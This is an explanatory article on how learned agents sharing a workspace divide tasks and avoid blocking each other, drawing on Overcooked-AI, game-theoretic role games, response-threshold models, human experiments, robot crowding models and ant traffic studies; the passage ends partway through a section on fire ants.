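# Emergent task allocation among learned agents sharing a workspace: how roles form and how agents avoid blocking one another

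## Several learned agents in one workspace, with nobody assigning the work

Emergent task allocation is a division of work that arises among several agents without anyone assigning them their parts. The agents may be robots or characters in a simulation. They are "learned" because a training process, not a programmer, produced the rule each one follows. The workspace they share is a bounded area with paths that may be too narrow for two agents and a limited number of stations, where the steps of the work happen.

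The example from here on is a small kitchen where two cooks have to make as many onion soups as they can. There is one pot, and the only way to it is an aisle one square wide. Each soup has these subtasks: carrying three onions to the pot one at a time, fetching a dish, filling it, and taking it to the serving counter. Either cook can do any of them.

The first of the kitchen's two problems is deciding who does which subtask. One cook could handle onions while the other handles dishes and serving, or each could make whole soups alone. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls the first arrangement a specialist team and the second a generalist team. A cook who keeps to some subtasks and leaves the rest to the partner has a role. If the cooks don't settle on an arrangement, both may bring an onion when the pot has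 room for only one, while nobody has gone for a dish.

The other problem is deciding who goes first. When a cook carrying an onion meets a cook carrying soup in the aisle, one of them has to back out. If neither does, they are in deadlock. If both retreat and then both return, they keep moving but make no progress, which is called livelock. Interference is the output a team loses to obstruction, collision and waiting. Mieczkowski and colleagues distinguish two sources of it: stations that only so many agents can use at once, and passages that restrict movement. Adding a second pot shortens the queue for the pot but doesn't relieve congestion in the aisle.

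A good division of work can also keep agents from blocking one another. If one cook stays by the pot and the other passes onions across a counter, neither has to get past the other. But there are usually several good divisions, and the cooks have to settle on the same one, a choice called a convention. Either cook could stay by the pot, and the arrangement fails only if both do or neither does.

Engineers often avoid these problems by assigning the work explicitly, through a central unit or an auction, neither of which the agents in the kitchen have. *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a centralised system as one in which a single unit holds all the information about the robots and makes every decision, which becomes harder as robots are added. In an auction, each robot uses an internal cost function to compute its own bid for a task.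 *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) describes this method as widely used.

### What the agents learn from

A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Here it is nearly always a neural network that takes in a description of the kitchen and outputs a probability for each possible move.

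In reinforcement learning, an agent starts out acting more or less at random and receives a numerical reward when something good happens. Training then adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. Most of the kitchen experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can shift in a single update. Since a soup takes many correct moves in a row, an untrained agent almost never receives a reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, therefore added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and reduced them to zero as training went on. These extra rewards encourage the agents to do the subtasks but don't specify which cook should do each one.

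Imitation learning needs no reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the moves a recorded player made. Carroll and colleagues trained clones on around 16 recorded human games per kitchen, but the clones did not reliably share a kitchen as the people had. They sometimes got stuck repeating one action, for instance walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a hand-written rule that made an agent take a random action after three or more steps in the same position.

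With a shared reward, every agent receives the same amount whenever the team succeeds, whoever did the work. This removes any conflict of interest, since no cook gains by hogging the pot. But a cook who stood in a corner while the partner made a soup gets the same reward as the partner, so it takes many games of training to determine whose moves mattered.

Partial observation means that an agent receives only part of the state of the workspace, such as the squares within a certain distance. In the original kitchen experiments, each cook's input covers the whole room; a later version, OvercookedV2, adds partial observation. Even a cook with a full view does not know what the partner is about to do, because both choose at the same moment. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that with full observation each agent could in principle work out all the best joint policies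 and play its part in one of them, and the team would fail only where the two had picked parts that do not fit together.

### Three degrees of independence

Research papers often describe agents as "independent", a word that covers at least three arrangements. In all three, each agent chooses its own moves after training, but the arrangements differ in how much the agents have in common.

Learned agents that share a workspace may be copies of one policy. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines independent learning as a method in which each agent treats all the others as part of its environment and acts only on its own observations. This definition describes how learning is calculated, and the agents in the paper's experiments still share one set of network parameters. *Emergent Coordination and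 Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) calls its learners "fully independent", although they all share their parameters and a store of experience, and differ only by an identity label in the input.

Such a label is useful because sharing a policy makes matching agents behave identically, as *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) warns. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) adds that sharing a policy can rule out distinct roles. However, two copies respond identically to the same input, and a cook at the onions and a cook at the pot have different inputs, so one policy can have them doing different jobs.

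Agents may instead have separate policies that are trained together. In the "two independent agents" setup of Mieczkowski and colleagues, each cook has its own network, and the pair learns in the same kitchen from the same reward. Most of the agents in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of multi-agent test environments, are also trained together, and a typical training run produces one agent for each place in the game. Separate networks can develop different roles without any label. Because the cooks learned alongside each other, one's habit of waiting at the entrance to the aisle can fit the other's habit of charging through. However, each cook also faces a kitchen whose behaviour keeps changing as the partner learns, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that this removes the usual guarantees that learning will converge.

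Finally, the policies may have trained separately, so that the agents first meet in the test and have had no chance to form a convention together. This is the most demanding of the three arrangements, though some versions are more demanding than others. Agapiou and colleagues place their trained agents among others that never appeared in training. Gessler and colleagues combine agents from ten runs of a single algorithm, with the same settings and different random starting points, so agents that have never met were still trained in very similar ways. Within each run, the two cooks were copies of one policy.

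The likely explanation for smooth coordination depends on which of these an experiment used. When two copies of a network pass each other smoothly, the network may have learned only how to share an aisle with itself. If agents that trained apart did the same, it would need another explanation, such as a kitchen with only one sensible way to move, or policies that respond to whatever the partner does.

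Two kinds of score separate these cases. A self-play score comes from agents playing with the partners they trained with. A cross-play score comes from putting together agents from separate training runs. With ten runs, Gessler and colleagues fill in a ten-by-ten grid of pairings: the diagonal holds the self-play scores and every other cell a cross-play score. ("Self-play" is also the name of the training method in which agents learn by playing with each other or with copies of themselves.)

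Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes of a drop in performance from self-play to cross-play. In some training runs, the agents may have learned the task badly. The policies may be brittle, so that a partner with slightly different timing or a slightly different path creates situations the agent never met in training. Or the two agents may follow incompatible conventions. The size of the drop does not show which of these causes is present.

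Carroll and colleagues describe a clash of conventions between learned agents and human partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their self-play agents usually relied on traffic moving in one direction for any given part of the job. People had no such preference, and the agents often collided with them and kept colliding until the human gave way. The researchers label this informal observation as speculation, but it illustrates how a habit that is harmless in self-play can obstruct a new partner.

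### The rules and layouts of Overcooked-AI

The kitchen example comes from Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built to test coordination. According to HumanCompatibleAI's project page, the agents "should split up tasks on the fly", and nothing in the software divides the tasks for them.

Two cooks move on a grid. At every time step, each chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the square the cook is facing. A cook can carry one item at a time. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 steps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and delivers it, and both cooks receive a reward of 20. Onions and dishes never run out. Carroll and colleagues score games of 400 steps, so one pot could yield at most 20 soups even if the cooks refilled it instantly. The pot is therefore a station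 in the full sense, because the cooks can't raise its capacity by working faster.

A move into an occupied square fails. Gessler and colleagues describe how their own version of the software, which they configured to match the original dynamics, handles collisions. The program first works out where each agent would end up if there were no collisions. It then returns any agents that collide to their previous squares and repeats the check, since a returned agent may now block another. Finally, it undoes any move in which two agents would have swapped places.

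Two cooks who meet head-on in the aisle both stay where they are for as long as they keep trying to pass. If they step towards the same empty square, neither gets it, because the rules contain no right of way. The program handles interactions with stations one after another, starting with the first agent on its list, so if two cooks reach for a pot at the same time, the one listed first acts first. Collisions carry no fine and cause no damage, but they waste time, which matters because the game is short. A lost step delays the next soup if the pot is empty, but may have no effect if the soup is still cooking.

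Carroll and colleagues designed most of their five layouts to test either movement or the division of work. The table also gives the average scores from Gessler and colleagues' ten training runs.

| Layout | Arrangement | What it mainly tests | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One pot and one serving point in a small shared space | Movement | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate kitchens, one nearer the onions, the other nearer the serving point | Division of work | 278 | 278 |
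| Coordination Ring | A narrow ring with onions and pots at opposite corners | Movement | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | A barrier between the cooks; onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving point on the other | Division of work | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | A larger ring with stations on all four sides | Both | 163 | 59 |

The labels in the third column are approximate. Coordination Ring has choke points at the corners that hold the ingredients and the pots (*MARS-RA*, 2026), and the cooks need to move in compatible directions as well as react quickly. In Counter Circuit, cooks often block one another on the narrow paths. The less obvious solution is to pass onions over the central counter instead of carrying them around it, which divides the work and also clears the path.

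The two layouts that test division of work differ in whether the cooks can choose their roles. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook could make whole soups, but *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that the layout rewards stable specialisation, since each side is closer to different things. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. The barrier determines their roles, so they only have to learn the handoff. A clean split of subtasks in that kitchen is therefore poor evidence that a division of work has emerged.

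The scores also suggest that tight space and unfamiliar partners are separate difficulties. Cramped Room is the easiest place to collide, yet strangers do almost as well there as training partners. Gessler and colleagues attribute this to the small number of high-scoring strategies, which would lead separate training runs to similar behaviour. In Coordination Ring, the average falls from about eleven soups with training partners to about five with strangers, though some pairs of strangers match the self-play score while many deliver only a few soups. In Forced Coordination, the two cooks can never get in each other's way, yet the score falls by 61 points with strangers, and some pairs average less than one delivery a game.

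## How identical agents come to take different roles

Without a barrier like the one in Forced Coordination, two newly created cooks have the same abilities, reward and choice of subtasks, so any lasting difference between them must have another source. A game with a single decision shows what that source can be.

### The two-agent role game

Two cooks choose at the same moment between fetching an onion and fetching a dish. The team scores 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Machine-learning papers call this the XOR game, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". If the first cook fetches the onion with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected score is

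J = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that only the first cook fetches the onion, and the second term is the chance that only the second cook does. The score reaches 1 when p = 1 and q = 0, and also when p = 0 and q = 1. These are the game's two conventions.

Suppose both cooks toss a fair coin, so that p and q are both ½. The score is ½, and neither cook can improve it alone, because any choice matches a fair coin half the time. The coin toss is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a point from which no single agent gains by changing its own strategy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about the same situation, with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work.

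The picture changes if both agents move at once. Write p = ½ + x and q = ½ + y, and the score simplifies to

J = ½ − 2xy

The score falls if both cooks drift towards onions, because x and y then have the same sign, and rises if they drift in opposite directions. The coin toss is therefore a saddle point, where the score is at a maximum along one line and a minimum along another.

This makes equal mixing unstable for separate learners. Suppose each cook repeatedly adjusts its own probability in the direction that raises the score, by a tenth of the slope each time. The slope is 1 − 2q for the first cook and 1 − 2p for the second, so each step widens the gap between p and q by 20% and moves their average 20% closer to ½. If the first cook starts at 0.51 and the second at 0.50, they reach about 0.53 and 0.47 after 10 steps, and 0.69 and 0.31 after 20. By step 26, one cook always fetches onions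 and the other always fetches dishes. The initial difference of one percentage point, which determines who takes which role, might come from the random starting weights of a network.

Only learners that start exactly equal and adjust without error would stay at the saddle point. Real training estimates the slope from sampled games, and the noise in those estimates pushes the learners away. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that separate policies trained this way can learn an optimal split, and note that the starting point strongly influences which split the policies reach.

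Some games do not push agents apart like this. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose one of three actions. The team earns a reward of 1 if all ten choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose a, and nothing otherwise. Once all ten have settled on a, small drifts towards b and c only reduce the reward, so the robots stay there even though dividing the roles would earn a higher reward. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain degenerate games, whenever the best strategy for identical agents involves randomising, it is unstable in the same way as the coin toss. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the best identical strategy they could find was unstable in this way in 36% to 60% of cases.

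### What separates copies of one policy

Two copies of one policy with identical observations cannot leave the saddle point, because both always fetch the onion with the same probability α, and these probabilities cannot move in opposite directions. Their expected score is 2α(1 − α), which peaks at ½ when α = ½, and further training cannot raise it above that.

Identical copies succeed less often as the team grows. Fu and colleagues extend the game to n agents and n subtasks, with a reward only if every agent picks a different subtask. With four agents, 24 of the 256 possible combinations succeed. Identical copies do best by choosing each subtask with equal probability, so four copies succeed about 9% of the time, and eight copies with eight subtasks would succeed about 0.2% of the time. *HyperMARL* (2024) reports the same pattern in training, where the score of a fully shared policy collapsed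 as the team grew in a "specialisation" game with 2 to 32 agents.

The simplest remedy is to give each agent an identity label, so that one set of weights can encode "agent 1 fetches onions, agent 2 fetches dishes". In the *HyperMARL* experiment, adding labels kept the shared policy close to the best possible score. Fu and colleagues tested labels in Bridge, a small grid world that resembles the kitchen's aisle. Two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge one square wide and have to swap ends, so one of them has to wait. Each step brings a penalty based on their distance from the goal. A shared policy without labels scored −0.64 on average, while a shared policy with labels and a pair of separate policies both scored −0.48, the best possible.

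Two widely used learning methods did even worse in Bridge, at −1.18 and −1.48. Both use value decomposition, which has each agent rank its own actions and assumes that the best team choice combines each agent's top-ranked action. Separate rankings cannot represent the role game, whether or not the agents share weights. If the first cook's ranking favours onions, the method undervalues the equally good split in which that cook fetches the dish. If both cooks rank the two jobs equally, the method rates all four combinations as equally good.

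Identical agents can use their positions instead of labels to take different roles, provided that they can observe those positions. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, trained agents to cover several goals in a simulated space. Two agents that shared one network and could not sense each other both headed for the midpoint between two goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each. When the shared-network agents were given a range sensor, the advantage of separate networks disappeared as the sensor's radius increased, because each agent could detect where the other was and pick a different goal. These agents would swap jobs if they swapped places, so whether their roles last depends on how much they move around.

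Identical agents can also come to take different roles through their history of play, if that history includes some chance. Suppose the cooks play the role game repeatedly, and each repeats its last choice if the team scored and tosses a coin if it didn't. Each round has a 50% chance of separating them, and once separated they stay that way, so the chance that they have split after five rounds is about 97%. The coin tosses have to be independent, since two copies that make the same random choices will always have the same history.

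Separate policies normally settle on one split of the work and keep it. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that they can alternate between splits if both agents see the same random signal, such as a coin flip. On heads, the first agent takes onions and the second takes dishes, and on tails they swap. A single random bit is enough for two splits. But this only works if the agents already respond to the coin in opposite ways, so identical copies without labels would gain nothing from it.

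### Roles that grow out of practice

An older model from biology needs neither a reward nor any view of the other workers. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, describe workers that respond only to how much work is waiting. Each task has a demand s, which grows over time and falls when somebody does the task. Each worker has a threshold t for each task, and takes up the task with probability

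s² / (s² + t²)

A worker whose threshold equals the demand has an even chance of starting the task. Each worker's threshold, t, then falls while it does the task and rises while it does not.

Suppose the demand for onions is 5 and both cooks have a threshold of 5. Each takes up the job with probability 25/50, or 50%. By chance, the first cook does more of the onion work for a while, so its threshold drops to 3 and the other's rises to 7. At the same demand, the first cook now responds with probability 25/34, about 74%, and the second with probability 25/74, about 34%. The first cook therefore gets more practice, and the gap tends to widen.

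| Demand for onions | Cook with threshold 3 | Cook with threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 8% |
| 5 | 74% | 34% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |

The cooks affect each other through the demand. When the practised cook keeps it low, the other hardly ever responds, which sharpens the division. When it surges, both respond, so the specialist gets help without having to ask. The finished split in the role game can't adjust in this way, because a cook with p = 0 never fetches an onion, however many are needed.

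Theraulaz and colleagues simulated five identical workers and two tasks. Every threshold started at 500, within a range of 1 to 1,000. Doing a task lowered a worker's threshold for it by 10 per unit of time, and not doing it raised the threshold by 1, so a worker became more responsive to any task that took up more than about 9% of its time. Small random disturbances, representing slight differences in local conditions, created the first differences between workers. Three workers specialised in the first task and two in the second. Demand for both tasks grew at the same rate, so workers in the smaller group had to spend more of their time on their task, about 80% compared with 55% in the larger group.

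Whether roles form depends on how fast the workers forget. In simulations with 100 workers, roles appeared only at intermediate rates of forgetting. When workers forgot very slowly, they all became specialists in both tasks, so they didn't divide the work, and when they forgot too fast, none of them specialised.

The model also makes a prediction that biologists can test. Theraulaz and colleagues removed the 50 specialists in one task from a simulated colony of 100 and later put them back. If the specialists were gone for more than about 1,700 time units, the remaining workers began to take over the task. After more than about 3,700, those workers tended to keep doing the task even when the specialists returned. With fixed thresholds, the remaining workers would still take over the task, but they would not keep it after the specialists came back.

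Workers in real colonies seldom start out identical, because they differ in age. *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance*, a study of a queenless ant, describes age as generally the main factor in what a worker does, with young workers nursing the brood and older ones foraging. The study also supports the idea that past work shapes later roles, as its title indicates. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) compared threshold models with experiments on ants and reached the conclusion in their title, *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*. The model is best read as proof that practice and a shared demand are enough to create roles, not as a full account of how ants divide labor.

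### Pairs of people who could not talk

Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone (2021), in *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, tested whether people can divide a job when they have very little information about each other. They put 90 Indiana University students into pairs, and the two partners played 60 rounds together on separate computers. The players did not know who their partner was and could not talk.

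In each round, the two players searched an 8-by-8 grid of tiles for a unicorn, which was hidden under one tile in half of the rounds. They uncovered tiles one at a time and then guessed whether a unicorn was present. A correct guess earned 32 points, a wrong guess lost 64, and each player lost a point for every tile that both had uncovered. Players saw each other's guesses, but they could see where their partner had searched only when a tile changed colour because both had uncovered it. The best plan was to search different parts of the grid and trust the partner's guess about the rest.

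The researchers scored the division as the number of tiles that at least one player uncovered, minus the overlap, divided by 64. They used only rounds without a unicorn, because finding one ends the search early. The average score rose from 0.36 in the first round to 0.738 in the last, and 26 of the 45 pairs divided the tiles successfully. Those pairs all needed at least 11 rounds, and most needed about 20.

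There are 2⁶⁴ ways to divide the grid, but only four kinds of stable division appeared: left and right, top and bottom, inside and outside, and everything and nothing. In the last kind, one player searched the whole grid while the other waited for the answer. This counts as a perfect division on the researchers' index, even though one player does all the work. Nobody searched a half, the centre or the border until round 4.

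Pairs that had overlapped heavily tended to divide the grid best in the next round if one player was stubborn and the other flexible. This raises the same problem as the role game, since the players have to differ in stubbornness before they can differ in where they search. The data suggest that this first difference can come from their earlier searches. Players whose search already resembled one of the simple regions were more likely to repeat it, and the coloured tiles gave the partner a hint about which region to avoid.

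Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone fitted three models to these choices. In the first, players had fixed preferences for certain regions. The second added a rule of repeating a region after a good score, similar to the coin-toss rule above. The third, which they call "focal regions as attractors", added a pull towards the simple region that a player's last search resembled, and towards the opposite of the region where the two players had overlapped. The third model fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Repeating what worked explained part of the behaviour, but a model with only that rule divided the grid less efficiently than people did.

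The study suggests that learned agents may need little communication to divide a task, but its players already shared a sense of what a natural half looks like, which an untrained network lacks. Even with that advantage, 19 of the 45 pairs failed. The experiment also did not test blocking, because two players could uncover the same tile without obstructing each other.

### When different roles raise the reward

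The role game rewards agents only for differing from each other, so roles necessarily help there. In other jobs, two agents that do the same mix of work may do just as well as two that specialize. Amir and colleagues work out which kind of reward makes specializing better.

In one model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function combines the agents' efforts on each task into a task score, and an outer function combines the task scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is the difference between the best reward available when agents may divide their effort differently and the best available when they must all divide it the same way.

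Whether different roles help depends on the curvature of the two functions. An inner function that rewards concentration (a Schur-convex function) gives a higher score when one agent supplies a whole unit of effort than when two agents supply half each. If all the agents divide their effort identically between tasks, the team can rearrange who supplies it so that agents concentrate on fewer tasks while the total effort on each task stays the same. Every task score then rises or stays the same. If the inner function instead rewards evenness (a Schur-concave function), the team can even out the agents' effort without lowering any task score, so different roles can never help.

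The outer function matters because identical agents could also all concentrate on the same task. For two cooks and two tasks, the table shows the team's reward when the inner function adds up either the squares of the cooks' efforts, which rewards concentration, or their square roots, which rewards evenness.

| How efforts and tasks combine | Both cooks split their effort evenly | Both cooks on one task | One cook on each task |
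|---|---|---|---|
| Squares; task scores added | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Squares; only the lower task score counts | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Square roots; only the lower task score counts | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, roles bring no gain because the cooks do equally well when they all work on one task. In the second, the team needs both tasks done and each task benefits from a dedicated cook, so roles double the best reward. In the third, roles reduce the best reward. Roles therefore help when the inner function rewards concentration and the outer function rewards balance between tasks. The role game is an extreme case because one cook is enough for each subtask and the team scores only if both subtasks have a cook.

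Roles help in level-based foraging, a standard test for learned agents. Agents on a grid collect food items, some of which need several agents at once. If every item needs only one agent, four agents who all go to the same square collect one item in a step, while four who spread out can collect four. In the Colonel Blotto game, by contrast, several colonels distribute troops across battlefields against a fixed opponent, and only the team's total on each battlefield matters. Roles don't help here, because two colonels who each send half their troops to each of two battlefields do exactly as well as two who take one battlefield each. Roles would help if troops under different colonels fought less well together.

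Both games depend on whether the combined effort on a task passes a threshold, but a colonel can divide an army, while an agent on a grid can occupy only one square at a time. Agents in a shared workspace share the grid agent's limit. This is a reason to expect some division of labour among them from moment to moment, but it doesn't imply that the same agent should always do the same subtask.

Amir and colleagues also tested the theory on agents that had to learn how to use their effort. In a simulated football drill, two learning players faced an opponent, and the researchers added a reward for attending to the ball and to the opponent. When that reward favored one player on each and depended on the less-covered of the two, teams with separate networks earned 1.76 more points of reward than teams with a shared network. When it averaged the players' efforts, the difference was 0.01. In the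 goal-covering task, separate networks did slightly worse under a few rewards that favored identical behavior, because they took longer to learn to act alike. Algorithms that deliberately make agents behave differently could therefore be counterproductive under such rewards.

The theory covers reward but not movement, and Amir and colleagues leave the effect of movement and other physical constraints as an open question. This is a large omission for the kitchen, because the shared reward there counts only delivered soups, so the reasons to take roles come mostly from the distances between stations, the single pot and the aisle. Mieczkowski and colleagues start from those constraints and predict that specialists do better where stations and passages keep agents from working in parallel.

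## Why more workers can get less done: models and ant studies of crowding

In the theory of Amir and colleagues, an extra agent never gets in anyone's way, but in a real workspace every agent takes up room. A third cook in a kitchen can share the work but also takes up space in the aisle, and beyond some number of cooks, adding another delays the others more than it helps.

### How agents obstruct one another

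A queue for a station such as a pot shortens when the cook using it finishes and leaves, but cooks who meet head-on in a narrow aisle stay blocked until one of them gives way.

Either one can turn into a deadlock or a livelock, and a deadlock doesn't need a narrow passage. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, describes an experiment by Ijspeert and colleagues in which small robots pulled sticks out of holes. Each stick needed two robots. The first lifted it halfway and held on until a second arrived. If there were fewer robots than sticks and the robots held on indefinitely, every robot ended up holding a different stick, with none free to help. Making the robots let go after a set time fixed this. With more robots than sticks, waiting indefinitely did no harm.

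Any of these conflicts can start a jam, which spreads as later arrivals block the way out. If two cooks meet head-on in an aisle and a third walks in behind one of them, the cook in the middle can no longer back out, even if willing to.

### Output as the team grows

Suppose that one worker alone produces one unit an hour, and that each of n workers loses a share c of its time to each of the others. The team then produces

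n(1 − c(n − 1))

With c = 0.1, output peaks at 3 units with five or six workers. The sixth worker produces half a unit but reduces the output of each of the other five by a tenth of a unit, so the team gains nothing. Ten workers together produce one unit, as much as one worker alone. Each of the ten still produces a tenth of a unit, so a worker that looked only at its own output would have no reason to leave.

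Whether output falls depends on how crowding slows workers down. Suppose instead that each extra worker lengthens everyone's job by a fixed fraction, c = 0.1, of the time a lone worker takes. The output of n workers is then n/(1 + c(n − 1)), which never falls and approaches a limit of 1/c, or 10 times the output of a lone worker.

| Workers | Each loses a tenth of its time per extra worker | Each job takes a tenth longer per extra worker |
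|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

The two curves are almost the same for small teams, so an experiment with two or three agents can't tell them apart.

In place of a constant c, Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, modelled what the robots do. The robots search an arena for small pucks and carry them to a home area. Each is searching, homing or avoiding another robot, and a set of equations tracks how many are in each state. Robots that come within sensing range of each other stop, turn by a random angle and drive on. Meetings depend on how many robots are moving and how many others they could meet, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the meetings. Lerman and colleagues estimate the time a robot needs to carry a puck home as

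h(1 + atN)

Here h is the time the trip home takes without collisions (16 seconds), a is the rate of detecting another robot on the way (0.08), t is the time it takes to avoid a robot once (3 seconds) and N is the number of robots. The trip takes about 35 seconds in a group of five and 54 in a group of ten.

When the robots in Lerman and Galstyan's model only had to collect pucks, total output kept rising with group size, though less than proportionally. When they also had to deliver the pucks, one group size finished fastest and larger groups took longer, because deliveries bring the robots together at the home area, where they meet more often. The predictions agreed well with simulations of one to ten robots collecting 20 pucks, but Lerman and colleagues had to let the avoidance time grow with the group, because a robot dodging one neighbour in a crowd often had to dodge again.

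Performance does not always peak and then decline as robots are added. Lerman and colleagues compare their result with a study by Sugawara and co-workers, in which the time to finish the job fell in proportion to the number of robots. They attribute the difference to the position of the home area, which was in the centre of Sugawara's arena but at the edge of theirs, where crowding was worse. Some swarms also benefit from additional robots because the robots help one another. *Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012) combines cooperation and interference in one general curve. When fitted to the group output in Lerman and Galstyan's data, the curve also predicts output per robot.

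### Two agents in one aisle

These models treat a meeting as a fixed or average delay, but its actual length depends on how the agents decide who gives way.

Suppose that two cooks meet in the aisle, and that at every step each one either pushes on or backs out. If they are identical, follow a fixed rule and see equivalent situations, they always make the same choice and stay in deadlock or livelock. If each instead backs out with probability p, independently of the other, exactly one of them does so with probability

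2p(1 − p)

This is also the score of two identical copies in the role game, and it again peaks at ½ when p = ½. The cooks can try again at the next step, so a meeting lasts two steps on average when p = ½, and between five and six for stubborn cooks with p = 0.1.

When two cooks meet, a priority rule such as "soup goes first" settles who goes first in one step, provided that both follow it. If a cook taking an onion to the pot follows "whoever is heading for the pot goes first" and meets a cook carrying soup away who follows "soup goes first", both push on and neither ever gets through. If they swapped rules, both would back out. A priority rule is therefore a convention, and it can fail between strangers, who may follow different rules. Deciding at random whether to back out is slower but needs no agreement. If one cook backs out half the time, each step has an even chance of ending the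 meeting, whatever the other cook does.

Randomness has a drawback if agents use it all the time. Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, studied robots in an open arena, where each robot heads for its own random goal and gets a new one on arrival. At each step a robot picks a direction at random from around the direction of its goal, and it stops when another robot is within a 120-degree sector in front of it. In open space both robots can turn away without harm, so a head-on pair gets free if at least one of them turns by more than 60 degrees.

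According to the formulas of Liu and colleagues, more scatter makes a stuck pair more likely to get free but lengthens every journey. With a standard deviation of half a radian (about 29 degrees), the pair has a 7% chance of getting free at each step, and journeys are 13% longer. With one radian (about 57 degrees), the chance rises to 50%, but journeys are 65% longer.

In the simulations, robots with no scatter got stuck in small clusters. A little scatter broke up the small clusters but left larger, rounder ones. With somewhat more, nearly all the robots ended up in a single jam. Above a critical level, that jam dissolved too, and output was highest just past this level. In teams of small wheeled robots, output also rose and then fell as either team size or scatter increased, and denser teams needed more scatter.

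Robots that turned at random only when something blocked them did about twice as well as robots that wandered constantly. At low densities, those that turned only when blocked nearly matched a central planner that computed collision-free paths for every robot. At high densities the planner did better, and its best output was more than three times theirs, but it needed far more computing time.

### Right of way among leaf-cutting ants

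Leaf-cutting ants follow a priority rule that determines which ant gives way. Strömbom and Dussutour (2018), in *Self-organized traffic via priority rules in leaf-cutting ants*, describe experiments in which the ants travelled between their nest and a supply of leaves along a trail 3 metres long and half a centimetre wide. Ants carrying leaves had the highest priority, outbound ants came next, and ants returning with nothing gave way to both. Every head-on meeting is between an outbound ant and a returning one, so one of the two always has priority. The ant that gave way usually moved to the side of the trail, and a collision caused a delay of about 0.8 seconds.

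Around 5,400 ants an hour passed the middle of this trail. They travelled in alternating inbound and outbound groups, which averaged about five ants and had at most 74. A leaf carrier usually led the inbound groups, and the unladen ants behind it did not overtake, although they could walk faster. At the speeds Strömbom and Dussutour use, following a carrier for the whole trail adds about 27 seconds to a 130-second journey. But *Priority rules govern the organization of traffic on foraging trails* (2009) estimates that an unladen ant walking alone would lose twice as much time to extra head-on meetings as it loses by keeping to its group's slow pace. Dussutour, Deneubourg and Fourcassié, in *Temporal organization of bi-directional traffic in the ant Lasius niger*, found that black garden ants also formed such groups, and that the groups kept journeys on a narrow bridge as short as on a wide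 one.

Strömbom and Dussutour simulated ants that always obeyed the priority rules, to test whether those rules are enough to produce the groups. The simulated groups averaged 4.2 ants and reached a maximum of 77, though more ants travelled alone than in reality. On a trail ten times as wide, the simulated ants turned aside instead of stopping. Leaf carriers then kept mostly to the centre, as real ones do, but this separation disappeared when the researchers made the ants stop instead. The same order of priority can therefore produce turn-taking in a narrow passage and partly separate lanes in a wide one. Because the simulation used speeds and a share of leaf carriers from the same experiments, it shows only that the rules are sufficient, and real ants may use others as well.

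### Fire ants in a narrow tunnel

A right-of-way rule determines who passes first, but it doesn't limit how many set out. In *Collective clog control*, Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues (2018) studied fire ants digging a tunnel about two ants wide, where the number of ants matters more than their order. The tunnel's end is a station that only a few ants can use at once, and every ant has to leave the way it came.

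The researchers put groups of about 30 workers in transparent containers of damp glass beads, painted the ants' abdomens in different colours, and filmed the end of the tunnel for 48 hours. They ran three trials at each of two moisture levels. Between 22% and 31% of the ants never went into the tunnel. The others shared the work very unequally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all ants do the same amount and 1 if one ant does everything, was about 0.75. According to Physics Today's *When the ants go marching in*, 30% of the ants did 70% of the work, and only three to five were digging at any time.

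In the first three hours, ants also turned back without a pellet of soil on 26% of trips in the drier material and 18% in the wetter, often because other ants were crowding the end of the tunnel. These retreats became more common as traffic increased.

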